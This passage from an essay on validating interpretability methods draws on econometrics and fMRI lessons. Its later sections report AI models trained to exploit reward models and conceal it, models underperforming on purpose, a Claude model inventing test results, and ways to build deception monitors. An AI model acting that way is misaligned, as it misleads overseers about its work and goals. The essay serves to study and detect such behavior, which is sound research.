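| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for all recorded traits and 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly mattered with the randomized controls, but with the survey comparison groups it could change an estimated gain into a large loss. The men in the PSID sample earned about $21,500 in 1978, while the trainees earned about $6,000, and no adjustment reliably removed the effect of that gap. Estimates across all the regression methods and survey groups ranged from −$15,578 to $1,714 for men and from −$3,363 to $3,578 for women.

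LaLonde asked whether an economist without the trial's results could have picked out the right estimate by checking each method on earnings in 1975. Nobody had started training that year, so a method that adjusts properly should find no difference in earnings between the trainees and the comparison group. When the comparison group was women who had received welfare, one method failed this check even though its estimate of $870 was only $19 from the trial's. When the group was narrowed to women who were also out of work, the adjusted gap in 1975 was only $100, so the method passed. However, its estimate was around $3,000, roughly three and a half times the trial's.

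The trial's own estimate was imprecise. LaLonde's standard error for men implies a 95% confidence interval from about −$50 to $1,800, so the program may have done nothing for them. But the interval excludes a loss of $8,000, which is enough to show that some of the methods had failed badly.

### Whether newer methods recover the answer

In 1989, James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed using more checks of this kind to discard bad methods. Imbens and Xu (2024) say in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that few researchers adopted the idea because many methods fit the data reasonably well and researchers could not use the checks to choose among them.

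Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results in 1999 using LaLonde's data on the men. They used the propensity score, which is the probability that someone with a given set of characteristics would be in the program. An unemployed 25-year-old who left school early has a much higher score than a married man with a steady job. Dehejia and Wahba compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores, and their estimates came close to the trial's.

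But Dehejia and Wahba had also changed the sample, keeping only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 trainees. This was sensible, because two years of past earnings give more information about a person than one. It also changed the target, since the trial's estimate for these men is $1,794, about twice the original. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that matching did not recover the trial's answer for LaLonde's full sample of men, which suggests that much of the success came from the choice of sample.

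Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data with ten methods, old and new. They first discarded people who had no close counterpart in the other group. For the men Dehejia and Wahba had studied, the estimates based on the CPS clustered around $1,911, the trial's figure for the remaining men. The estimates based on the PSID were also close to one another, but all were negative, while the trial's figure was $306. The PSID estimates are too imprecise for this difference to be statistically significant.

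They then repeated the check using 1975 earnings, in what is now called a placebo test. Even with the CPS data, every method estimated that the program had greatly reduced earnings in a year before it began. The agreement between the CPS estimates and the trial was therefore at least partly luck. It also held only on average. When Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for men with different characteristics, the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS data.

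A test with a known answer can mislead a field if everyone uses the same one. Imbens and Xu suspect that this dataset gave researchers "a false sense of confidence" in modern methods. Most methodological papers had used the trainees with the CPS comparison group, and that combination was unusually favorable.

The dispute changed how economists work. They now usually state that their estimates assume participants would have earned the same on average without the program as nonparticipants with the same recorded characteristics. They check that the two groups overlap enough to compare, and they run placebo tests more often, although Imbens and Xu think researchers should run them more routinely. A later national study of job training included a comparison like LaLonde's in its original design. Nearly 40 years after LaLonde asked whether methods without randomization can recover the true effect,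 Imbens and Xu conclude that they sometimes can.

### The dead salmon

Brain-imaging researchers ran a simpler known-answer test, in which the correct result was no effect. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. To find the voxels that respond to a task, software tests each one separately. A scan can have 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of p < 0.001 will flag about 130 of them by chance even if the brain does not respond at all.

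In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports that at p < 0.001, one cluster of voxels in the fish's brain cavity and another in its spinal column appeared to respond. Both clusters disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even at lenient thresholds.

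The major software packages already included such corrections. But in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, only 60% to 75% of the relevant papers had used one, and at one conference session only nine of 42 presenters had. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers did not want to lose results, since a correction also makes real effects harder to detect. The salmon test could reveal false positives but not missed effects, because a dead salmon has no brain activity to detect, so a method that never reported any activity would have passed.

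### Testing the corrections on resting brains

The salmon study showed that researchers needed a correction, but it did not show that the existing corrections worked. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested those corrections on scans of healthy people who had been given no task. They made up a schedule of tasks, analyzed the scans as if the people had followed it, and drew two groups at random. Any difference that the software found between the groups was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted how often the software found a difference.

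The most popular corrections work on clusters. The software keeps the voxels that pass a first threshold, then tests whether any group of neighboring voxels among them is larger than chance would produce. At the usual setting, it should find a false cluster in 5% of analyses. With a loose first threshold of p = 0.01, the rate reached 60%. *Cluster failure* (2016), the final version of the study, covers about 3 million analyses and reaches the same conclusion. Stricter first thresholds gave much lower error rates, though usually still above 5%. Many researchers used an informal rule instead of a correction, p < 0.001 with at least ten neighboring voxels, which produced a false cluster 50% to 90% of the time in nearly all the software.

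The researchers also traced the cause to the standard formulas' assumption that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the formulas predict. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling people between the two groups many times and recording the largest cluster each time. A cluster from the original grouping counts as significant only if it is larger than almost all of those. The test's error rate was close to 5% for comparisons between groups, but it was less reliable for testing whether a single group showed any activity.

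*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the study, argues that the failure occurs only with a loose first threshold and was already well known. Specialists may have known about it, but many users either did not know or did not act on it. Other critics doubted that the resting scans were a fair test. If everyone is assigned the same imaginary schedule, the software might detect real responses that people tend to have at the same moments, such as a reaction to the start of the scan. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tested this in *Cluster failure revisited* by giving each person a different schedule, and the error rates did not fall.

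### How many papers were affected

The 2016 paper implied that its findings cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, and newspapers repeated the number. Thomas Nichols, one of the researchers, soon regretted it. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he made a rough estimate from surveys of the literature:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The factors are the shares of papers that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters to do so, and chose a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols rounded the result to 3,500. The same method gives an estimate of about 13,000 papers that did not correct for multiple tests at all. The journal first refused to publish a correction, saying it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

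The 3,500 papers were not all wrong, because a strong effect remains significant under a better test. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explains that a 70% chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70% of findings are false. A study that finds nine real clusters and one false one contains a false positive, but only a tenth of its findings are wrong.

### Whether brain-imaging practice improved

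Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 95.6% of 388 fMRI papers from 2017 corrected for multiple tests. Earlier surveys put the share anywhere from 59% to 94%, but they covered different journals and years, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

The first threshold changed less. About 53% of the 2017 papers that used clusters had a looser threshold than 0.001 or did not report one, compared with about 61% in the early 2010s. Yeung collected the papers only a year after the 2016 study, so many of the analyses were probably finished before it came out. Many researchers also seem to have used their software's default threshold. Of the studies that used SPM, whose default is 0.001, 71% met the recommended standard, compared with only 23% of those that used FSL, whose default was 0.01.

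*Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* describes a faster change among researchers who combine the results of many imaging studies. In 2016, an influential paper recommended one correction and warned against another, and the latest version of a popular program made the recommended correction its default. That correction became the most common method the same year. Because the paper and the new default came out together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the change.

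Making a better method available does not ensure that researchers will use it. All three major fMRI packages now offer permutation tests, and two did before the 2016 study, but only six of the 270 cluster studies in Yeung's survey used one. Attitudes may have changed more than habits. In Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*, Nichols said that five years earlier, colleagues would have dismissed such work as mere complaining.

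### Restricting p-values without a replacement

In 2015, the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* tried to reform statistical practice by banning p-values and confidence intervals from the journal. A year later, the American Statistical Association issued a statement that kept p-values but warned against common misreadings. The association said that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and should not settle a scientific question just by falling below a threshold. It mentioned several alternatives but did not prescribe one.

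Ronald Fricker and coauthors later read all 31 papers that the journal published in 2016 to see what researchers did without the banned tools. Most researchers relied on averages and percentages to describe their samples. In several papers, the conclusions were stronger than significance tests would have supported, and readers usually lacked the information to notice.

This evidence is limited because Fricker and coauthors judged the papers partly by the standard the journal had rejected and did not compare them with pre-ban papers, which may also have overstated their results. But the ban clearly did not stop overclaiming, and it removed one way to detect it. Researchers still had to decide which differences to take seriously, and many seem to have done so by eye. The brain-imaging critics had an easier task because they could offer users a stricter threshold or a permutation test to replace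 the method that failed.

### Dead salmons in interpretability

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness that brain imaging had before it adopted statistical safeguards. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

They also ran a small test modelled on the salmon study. They put 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and looked for signs that it represented whether a review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of the review. A correction would probably remove those correlations. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and a correction would not change that result. The random network still distinguishes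 words, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment, so the probe's success does not show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

The obvious remedy is to compare a result with what the same method finds in random networks, not with guessing. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network. The researcher repeats the analysis on B random networks, counts the number k on which the probe does at least as well, and calculates

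p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on each of 20 random networks, p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. But if its accuracy is 80% on the trained network and averages 74% on the random ones, and guessing would score 50%, training accounts for only 6 of the 30 percentage points above guessing. In Méloux and colleagues' probing experiments, such comparisons eliminated some findings and made others much weaker.

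Instead of randomizing all the weights, a researcher can randomize a single block of the network, shuffle the labels or use a copy from partway through training. Each comparison tests something different. For example, a researcher can use a partly trained copy, but not a fully random network, to show when a feature appeared.

Their proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates has a precise form. An explanation e is a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if someone changed a certain activation. Its error is

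L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher has to say which questions count, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure the error. Existing scores fit this scheme. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

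An explanation may beat every random network in a comparison and still tie with a different explanation of the trained network. Researchers may be able to break such a tie by asking more questions, but not by measuring the same answers more precisely. If the tie remains, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one. They do not apply the scheme to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, or to studies of what people understand from an explanation.

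Méloux and colleagues accept that the scheme can't prevent researchers from choosing questions that favor their preferred explanation, and ask only that researchers disclose the choice. Economists reached a similar position after LaLonde. They could not remove the assumption behind their estimates, but they learned to state it and look for evidence against it.

### What interpretability has instead of a trial

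LaLonde had a trusted answer to the question the other methods were used to answer. Interpretability researchers rarely have one. Tests on random networks are more like the salmon test, because they can expose false positives but cannot show whether a method finds a mechanism that exists.

Results from a random network are harder to interpret than results from the dead salmon. Any finding that the salmon was thinking about the photographs had to be false, but a method may describe a random network's processing correctly.

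Models with planted goals come closer to LaLonde's trial. But the trial involved real job seekers, whereas researchers build these models for the test. A goal trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose on its own. Real test cases also call for caution, because methods that recovered the answer of LaLonde's trial with one survey failed with another, although the trainees were the same.

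Interpretability researchers have one advantage over economists, who cannot observe the same man in 1978 both with and without the training. A researcher can run a network on the same input as often as necessary, changing one activation each time, and directly measure the effect on the output. However, researchers cannot directly measure which algorithm the network uses.

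## What good validation norms for interpretability would require

Researchers cannot directly measure which algorithm a network uses, so they have to agree on what indirect evidence is good enough. A validation norm is a shared rule about what evidence a claim needs before others rely on it. Brain imaging gained such a norm when almost everyone in the field began to correct for multiple comparisons. Interpretability researchers have proposed many norms but tried only a few.

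### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability claims to meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same explanation turns up in repeated runs and holds for new kinds of input. It is predictive if researchers can use it to work out correctly how the model will behave in cases nobody has tried.

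Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The model has to choose a gender for the doctor and picks the masculine "el doctor." Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron controls the choice. The neuron may detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it may detect men. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, however often someone repeats the experiment. A sentence about a female doctor can separate them, because they make different predictions about it.

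Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models, one of the four families, first predict concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then base their answers on those concepts.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
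| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgments made without a scoring rule. They cover whole families of methods, but an experiment can only refute a particular claim. For example, attention weights get a "no" for falsifiability, even though Jain and Wallace designed experiments that could have refuted specific claims about them. The standards work better for judging single claims than whole families of methods.

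### Controls for the variable in question

A claim can also pass a test for reasons that have nothing to do with what it says. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control for this. The researcher repeats the experiment with as much as possible unchanged, but removes the identity of the variable under study. Only the difference between the two results counts as evidence:

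specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

In the test of this idea, language models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this hint raised how often they chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers afterwards. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the hint still influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

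In the most promising model, one direction in the activations closely tracked which answer the hint had named. Changing the activations along that direction had more effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. Eftekharizadeh then ran the same procedure with the hint labels scrambled. The resulting direction had nothing to do with the actual hints but produced 61 to 76% of the original direction's effect.

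Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish the claim, because the hint might act through a part of the network the experiment did not alter. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and the control had changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the pass.

Safety audits could use the same controls. In the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, researchers could replace the evaluation-awareness vector with one built from the same prompts with scrambled labels, scaled to change the activations by the same amount. Any misbehavior this caused would be unrelated to evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they consider unlikely, that the original vector caused the misbehavior because it contained concepts related to misalignment. This control would not rule that out.

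### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers who decide what counts as success after seeing their results can nearly always find some. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analyzing a small network trained to keep track of nested brackets. To count as correct, an explanation had to meet all of them:

- Its outputs differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on average, on a standard measure of divergence.
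- Its weights match the network's to within 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that do not change what the network computes.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone alters a component have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects.
- Its predictions of how much performance drops when someone removes a component also have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured drops.

In the main trial, only the test on outputs could realistically have failed, and it failed narrowly, at 1.74 times the threshold. The weights were bound to match because McCann had built the explanation from the network's own weights. The predicted effects were also bound to match the measured ones, apart from a small numerical error, because they came from Integrated Gradients, whose completeness axiom guarantees this. When McCann applied the explanation to separately trained networks, where these tests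 could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

McCann kept the thresholds fixed but changed the method behind two of them. The original way of predicting effects gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on five networks, so McCann replaced it with Integrated Gradients. The change had a sound technical reason, and McCann reports it openly, but it turned a test that the explanation was failing into one that it was certain to pass. A norm of this kind should therefore require researchers to fix the whole procedure in advance and to describe a plausible result that would count as failure.

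### Rerunning the code

Readers usually have to trust that a paper's code did what the text describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks this for mechanistic interpretability papers. It compares the report with the code, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results independently, and tests whether the findings carry over to a new model or new data.

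They tried the agent on 30 research projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of missing packages or code that did not run. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 but the rerun gave 0.72, because the original analysis had used only some of the examples.

Human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of those and 51 that the reviewers missed. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code.

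The failure rate is weak evidence about published work by people, because AI agents produced most of the projects. The agent's count may also be too high, because it recorded a failure if any of its three runs found one, and only one person reviewed each project. But the drop in agreement is large enough to show that reading a report is a poor substitute for running its code.

Rerunning code can confirm a result, but not the researchers' interpretation of it. For instance, Guided Backpropagation produces the same saliency map every time it is run, but it also produces nearly the same map for an untrained network.

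### Reporting checklists

A checklist makes researchers state choices that affect their results but that readers might miss in the code. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for feature attributions. It covers the question (such as which output the attribution explains and what baseline it uses), the method (such as its value function and approximation error) and the evidence (such as a sanity check and known ways the method can fail).

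The sample report for a credit-risk model is one paragraph long. It states that the reference data are 1,000 records from the training set, and warns that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two have a correlation of 0.71. A loan officer could use that warning without understanding the mathematics.

Moshkovitz and colleagues go beyond disclosure with a five-point checklist that requires a precise definition of the goal, falsifiable claims, a faithfulness test that fits the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users in a realistic setting. They accept that there may be no single paper that meets all five, but point to existing work that meets each requirement.

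Neither team has tested whether its checklist changes what researchers do, but evidence from medicine is mildly encouraging. In 2012, Lucy Turner and coauthors reviewed studies of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. They found that reports were more complete in journals that endorsed it, although many still left out important details. A checklist for mechanistic work should also ask for identification assumptions, because Lin and Liu found that prominent papers rarely state them clearly.

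### Neutral comparisons and phases of evidence

These norms still allow a method's inventors to test it themselves. In 2013, the statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix and coauthors called for neutral comparison studies, which compare existing methods without introducing a new one. The team running one should be about equally familiar with all the methods and should choose its datasets and measures for reasons it can defend.

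Three years earlier, Boulesteix and her colleagues had demonstrated the problem with a new method for classifying gene-expression data that was no better than its rivals. They made it look superior by trying many variants, settings and datasets and picking the favorable results.

Some of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation took part in the pixel-deletion study that ranked it first. A neutral team might have chosen a different definition of relevance, although the inventors' involvement doesn't make the result wrong. A method's inventors usually know best how to set it up, so a neutral team could let them check the settings but not choose the tests.

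Georg Heinze, Boulesteix and other coauthors later proposed four phases of evidence for statistical methods, modeled on the phases of drug trials:

1. Researchers propose the idea and support it with reasoning or proofs.
2. They test it in a narrow setting.
3. They compare it with other methods in a wide range of settings.
4. Further studies establish when the method is the best choice, when it is not, and how it can mislead.

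On this scale, a uniqueness theorem for an attribution method is phase 1 evidence. Sparse autoencoders had a phase 1 argument in the superposition hypothesis and phase 2 results from small language models in 2023. Researchers scaled them up to leading models within about a year, but many of the broad comparisons with simpler tools came only in 2025. Under a norm based on phases, researchers could still have scaled them up, but anyone deciding how much to invest could have seen what evidence was missing.

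### Auditing games

An auditing game is a known-answer test that resembles a real safety investigation. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and coauthors, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known example in 2025.

Researchers gave a language model the goal of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit many of these supposed mistakes and to avoid admitting that it did. The finished model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited mistakes that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a set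 of specific behaviors.

Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found its problematic goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully designed conversations with the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

The game shows that people can find a planted goal if they have enough access, but not which tool was responsible, because only four teams took part and the successful ones combined several methods. Nanda and colleagues admire the work but point out that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, which might not work for a goal that nobody wrote documents about.

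Later versions made it easier to compare tools. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single AI agent playing the same game found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Abhay Sheshadri and coauthors, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped AI agents, but the agents did best with tools that only generated varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help an agent that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output.

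In another game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, one team trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The rest were ordinary models with nothing to find. A second team could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Training the models on correct answers brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Without the ordinary models, the second team could not have measured how often it raised false alarms.

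### A worked example: a feature said to detect deception

Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model and finds a feature that tends to be active when the model lies. The team wants to use the feature to monitor the model.

The claim "this feature detects deception" is too vague to test. Researchers first have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, for instance by counting a false statement as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to lie. They can then make a testable claim, such as that the feature flags at least 90% of lies and no more than 1% of honest answers at a threshold fixed in advance.

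The first null model accounts for the team's search for the feature. Suppose the team searched 16,384 features for the one that best separated 20 lies from 20 honest answers. If every feature were active at random on half of the transcripts, about 18 of them would still match at least 30 of the 40 labels. The team should shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search many times, and check that the real feature separates lies from honest answers better than the best features from those searches separate the shuffled labels. It should then test the feature on new transcripts.

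The team should also train a sparse autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights. If one of its features separates the transcripts equally well, the lies probably differ from the honest answers in their wording, and the feature found in the trained model may be detecting that difference.

A simple baseline is a linear probe trained on the same labels. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and coauthors at Apollo Research built such a probe for Llama 3.3 70B. When they set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. The team's feature should beat a similar probe on its own model or catch lies that the probe misses. It should also beat a language model that only reads the transcripts, since otherwise there is no reason to look inside the model.

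For a known-answer test, a second team trains 20 models to have a tendency to lie and 20 controls in the same way but without the lying. The first team does not know which models are which. Even if the feature identifies all 20 lying models, the method could still miss up to 14% of such models, at 95% confidence. The controls show how often the feature wrongly flags an honest model.

The main untested assumption is that a model's spontaneous lies activate the same feature as lies that researchers requested or planted. One reason to doubt this is that a "refusal" feature described by Lee and colleagues, which researchers had identified in chat-formatted data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. If deception takes a different form in a long coding task than in a short quiz, the deception feature could miss it too.

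How much this matters depends on what the feature is used for. Suppose the model has a million conversations, of which 100 contain a lie, and the feature performs as claimed. It flags 90 of the lies along with about 10,000 honest conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The flags are still useful to reviewers who would otherwise read all million conversations, provided they can check each flag in some other way. But they would be a bad basis for penalizing the model in training, because nearly all the penalties would fall on honest answers.

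If the developer instead wants to treat an inactive feature as evidence that the model is safe to release, false alarms matter less and missed lies matter much more. The result then depends heavily on the untested assumption.

### Whether strict norms would stifle exploration

Richard Ngo cited Newton in response to Google DeepMind's change of direction. He worries that researchers who always ask which project will have the most impact will miss the most important discoveries.

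This is an objection to a way of choosing projects, and a validation norm need not tell anyone what to study. Ngo later said in the same discussion that he wants more scientific approaches to alignment, and that one sign of such an approach is that "if it works, we'll know in advance." Knowing in advance requires stronger evidence than a developer would have if it tried something and hoped for the best.

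*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the story of Galileo. Venice's senators valued his telescope because it could show them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a comparable opportunity to study what thinking is. Such work can also have practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design for language models.

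These are good reasons to fund curious people, but what they report still needs to be checked. Other astronomers could look for Jupiter's moons with their own telescopes, and Galileo's discovery would be much less impressive if they had found nothing.

Others expect standards to emerge on their own, since deep learning advanced for years by trial and error with little theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success, which was how well models predicted, and that explanation methods have no equivalent. They mainly criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research that seeks a scientific understanding of networks. That exemption may be too generous, because other researchers build on scientific claims too. A better rule would let people publish findings freely if they label them as exploratory, and require more evidence when somebody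 wants to rely on them.

### Problems with proxy tasks and planted behaviors

A norm that requires success on a proxy task can fail if researchers choose the wrong task, as they did with reconstruction error. Even a well-chosen task can stop being informative once researchers optimize for it. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark in which models write "I should lie now" in their reasoning, then miss every lie by a model that does not write such statements. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly would help, as would asking an outside team to look for cases where a tool scores well for the wrong reason.

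Proxy tasks may also favor quick fixes over understanding. Looking inside a model takes more work than prompting it, so a tool for doing this may lose to one that takes less work, even if it has taught researchers something. Nanda and colleagues partly address this by counting a successful prediction as a proxy task. A researcher who correctly predicts what a particular intervention will do has given evidence of understanding without having to improve any safety measure. The prediction has to be one that a simpler explanation would get wrong.

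Planted behaviors may also be unlike natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the agents found planted behaviors more easily when models had learned them from documents than when models had learned them from example conversations. If the planting method matters that much, a tool's score on planted behaviors may be a poor guide to how well it detects goals that arise during ordinary training. Testing on several planting methods, including some that the tool's developers have not seen, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

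Researchers could supplement these tests with natural cases in which a separate record proves what happened, such as the coding session in which a Claude model invented test results. A large collection of such cases would show whether a tool detects fabrications that nobody planted. It would still omit fabrications that nobody has caught, which may be the hardest to detect.

Validation also takes time, which is a serious objection for people who expect dangerous AI systems soon. Agents like the one built by Bai and colleagues can speed up some of the work by rerunning code faster than people can. Researchers can also share the materials that take the most resources to produce, such as planted models, their controls, and sparse autoencoders trained on random networks. They can save more time by matching the amount of evidence they gather to how the claim will be used.

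### Evidence for publication, audits and release decisions

It would be wasteful to require the same evidence for publishing a paper, pursuing a lead in an audit and releasing a model, because mistakes in these decisions do very different amounts of harm.

| Use of the claim | Likely harm if it is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing it as a finding | Other researchers waste time | A test it could have failed, a null model, working code and stated assumptions |
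| Using the tool in an audit | Auditors follow false leads or overlook a problem | Comparison with simple baselines, and error rates on planted models and controls |
| Resting a release decision on it | An unsafe model reaches users | Replication by a neutral team, miss rates for several kinds of planted and natural behavior, and support from a different type of evidence |

Auditors can use a tool before anybody fully understands it, as long as they can check what it finds. In the session with the invented test results, for example, the transcript was enough to confirm the natural language autoencoder's reading. A tool used this way only has to suggest good places to look more often than methods that take less effort do. If it finds nothing, auditors should not treat that as reassuring until they know how much it misses.

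Release decisions need different standards for evidence of danger and evidence of safety. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reason enough for a developer to investigate further or delay a release, even though the true rate of misalignment remained unknown. If the measured rate had stayed at 0% under steering, that would have been weak evidence of safety, because the steering vector removed only part of the model's awareness that it was being tested.

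No interpretability tool described here has the evidence in the last row of the table. Developers can still use these tools to find reasons not to release a model. When they decide to release one, their case for its safety should hold up even if the tools missed something.
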